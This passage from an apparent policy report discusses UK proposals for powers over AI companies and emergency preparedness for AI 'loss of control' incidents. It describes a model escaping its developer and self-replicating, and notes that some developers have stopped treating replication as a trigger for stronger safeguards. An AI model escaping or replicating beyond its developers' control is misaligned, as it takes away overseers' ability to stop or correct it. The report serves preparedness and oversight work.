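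Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in early September that ministers were instead considering restrictions on access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a new clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. This could help officials identify an attacker, the problem that troubled the participants at RAND. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had asked for more, including emergency powers to direct AI companies'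 actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models, according to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary of its report by the law firm Burges Salmon.

AI companies will probably be the first to see signs that one of their models has escaped, but their safety rules offer little guidance on when to raise the alarm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers agree on such thresholds and practise using them. Since then, as described earlier, Anthropic has stopped treating self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a list for further research.

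Those changes concern what a company must do before it releases a model, so a company could still have a good emergency plan. But a developer that no longer tracks whether its models can replicate may be slower to notice when one does. The delay would come in the first days after an escape, when switching off a few servers might still be enough to stop the model.
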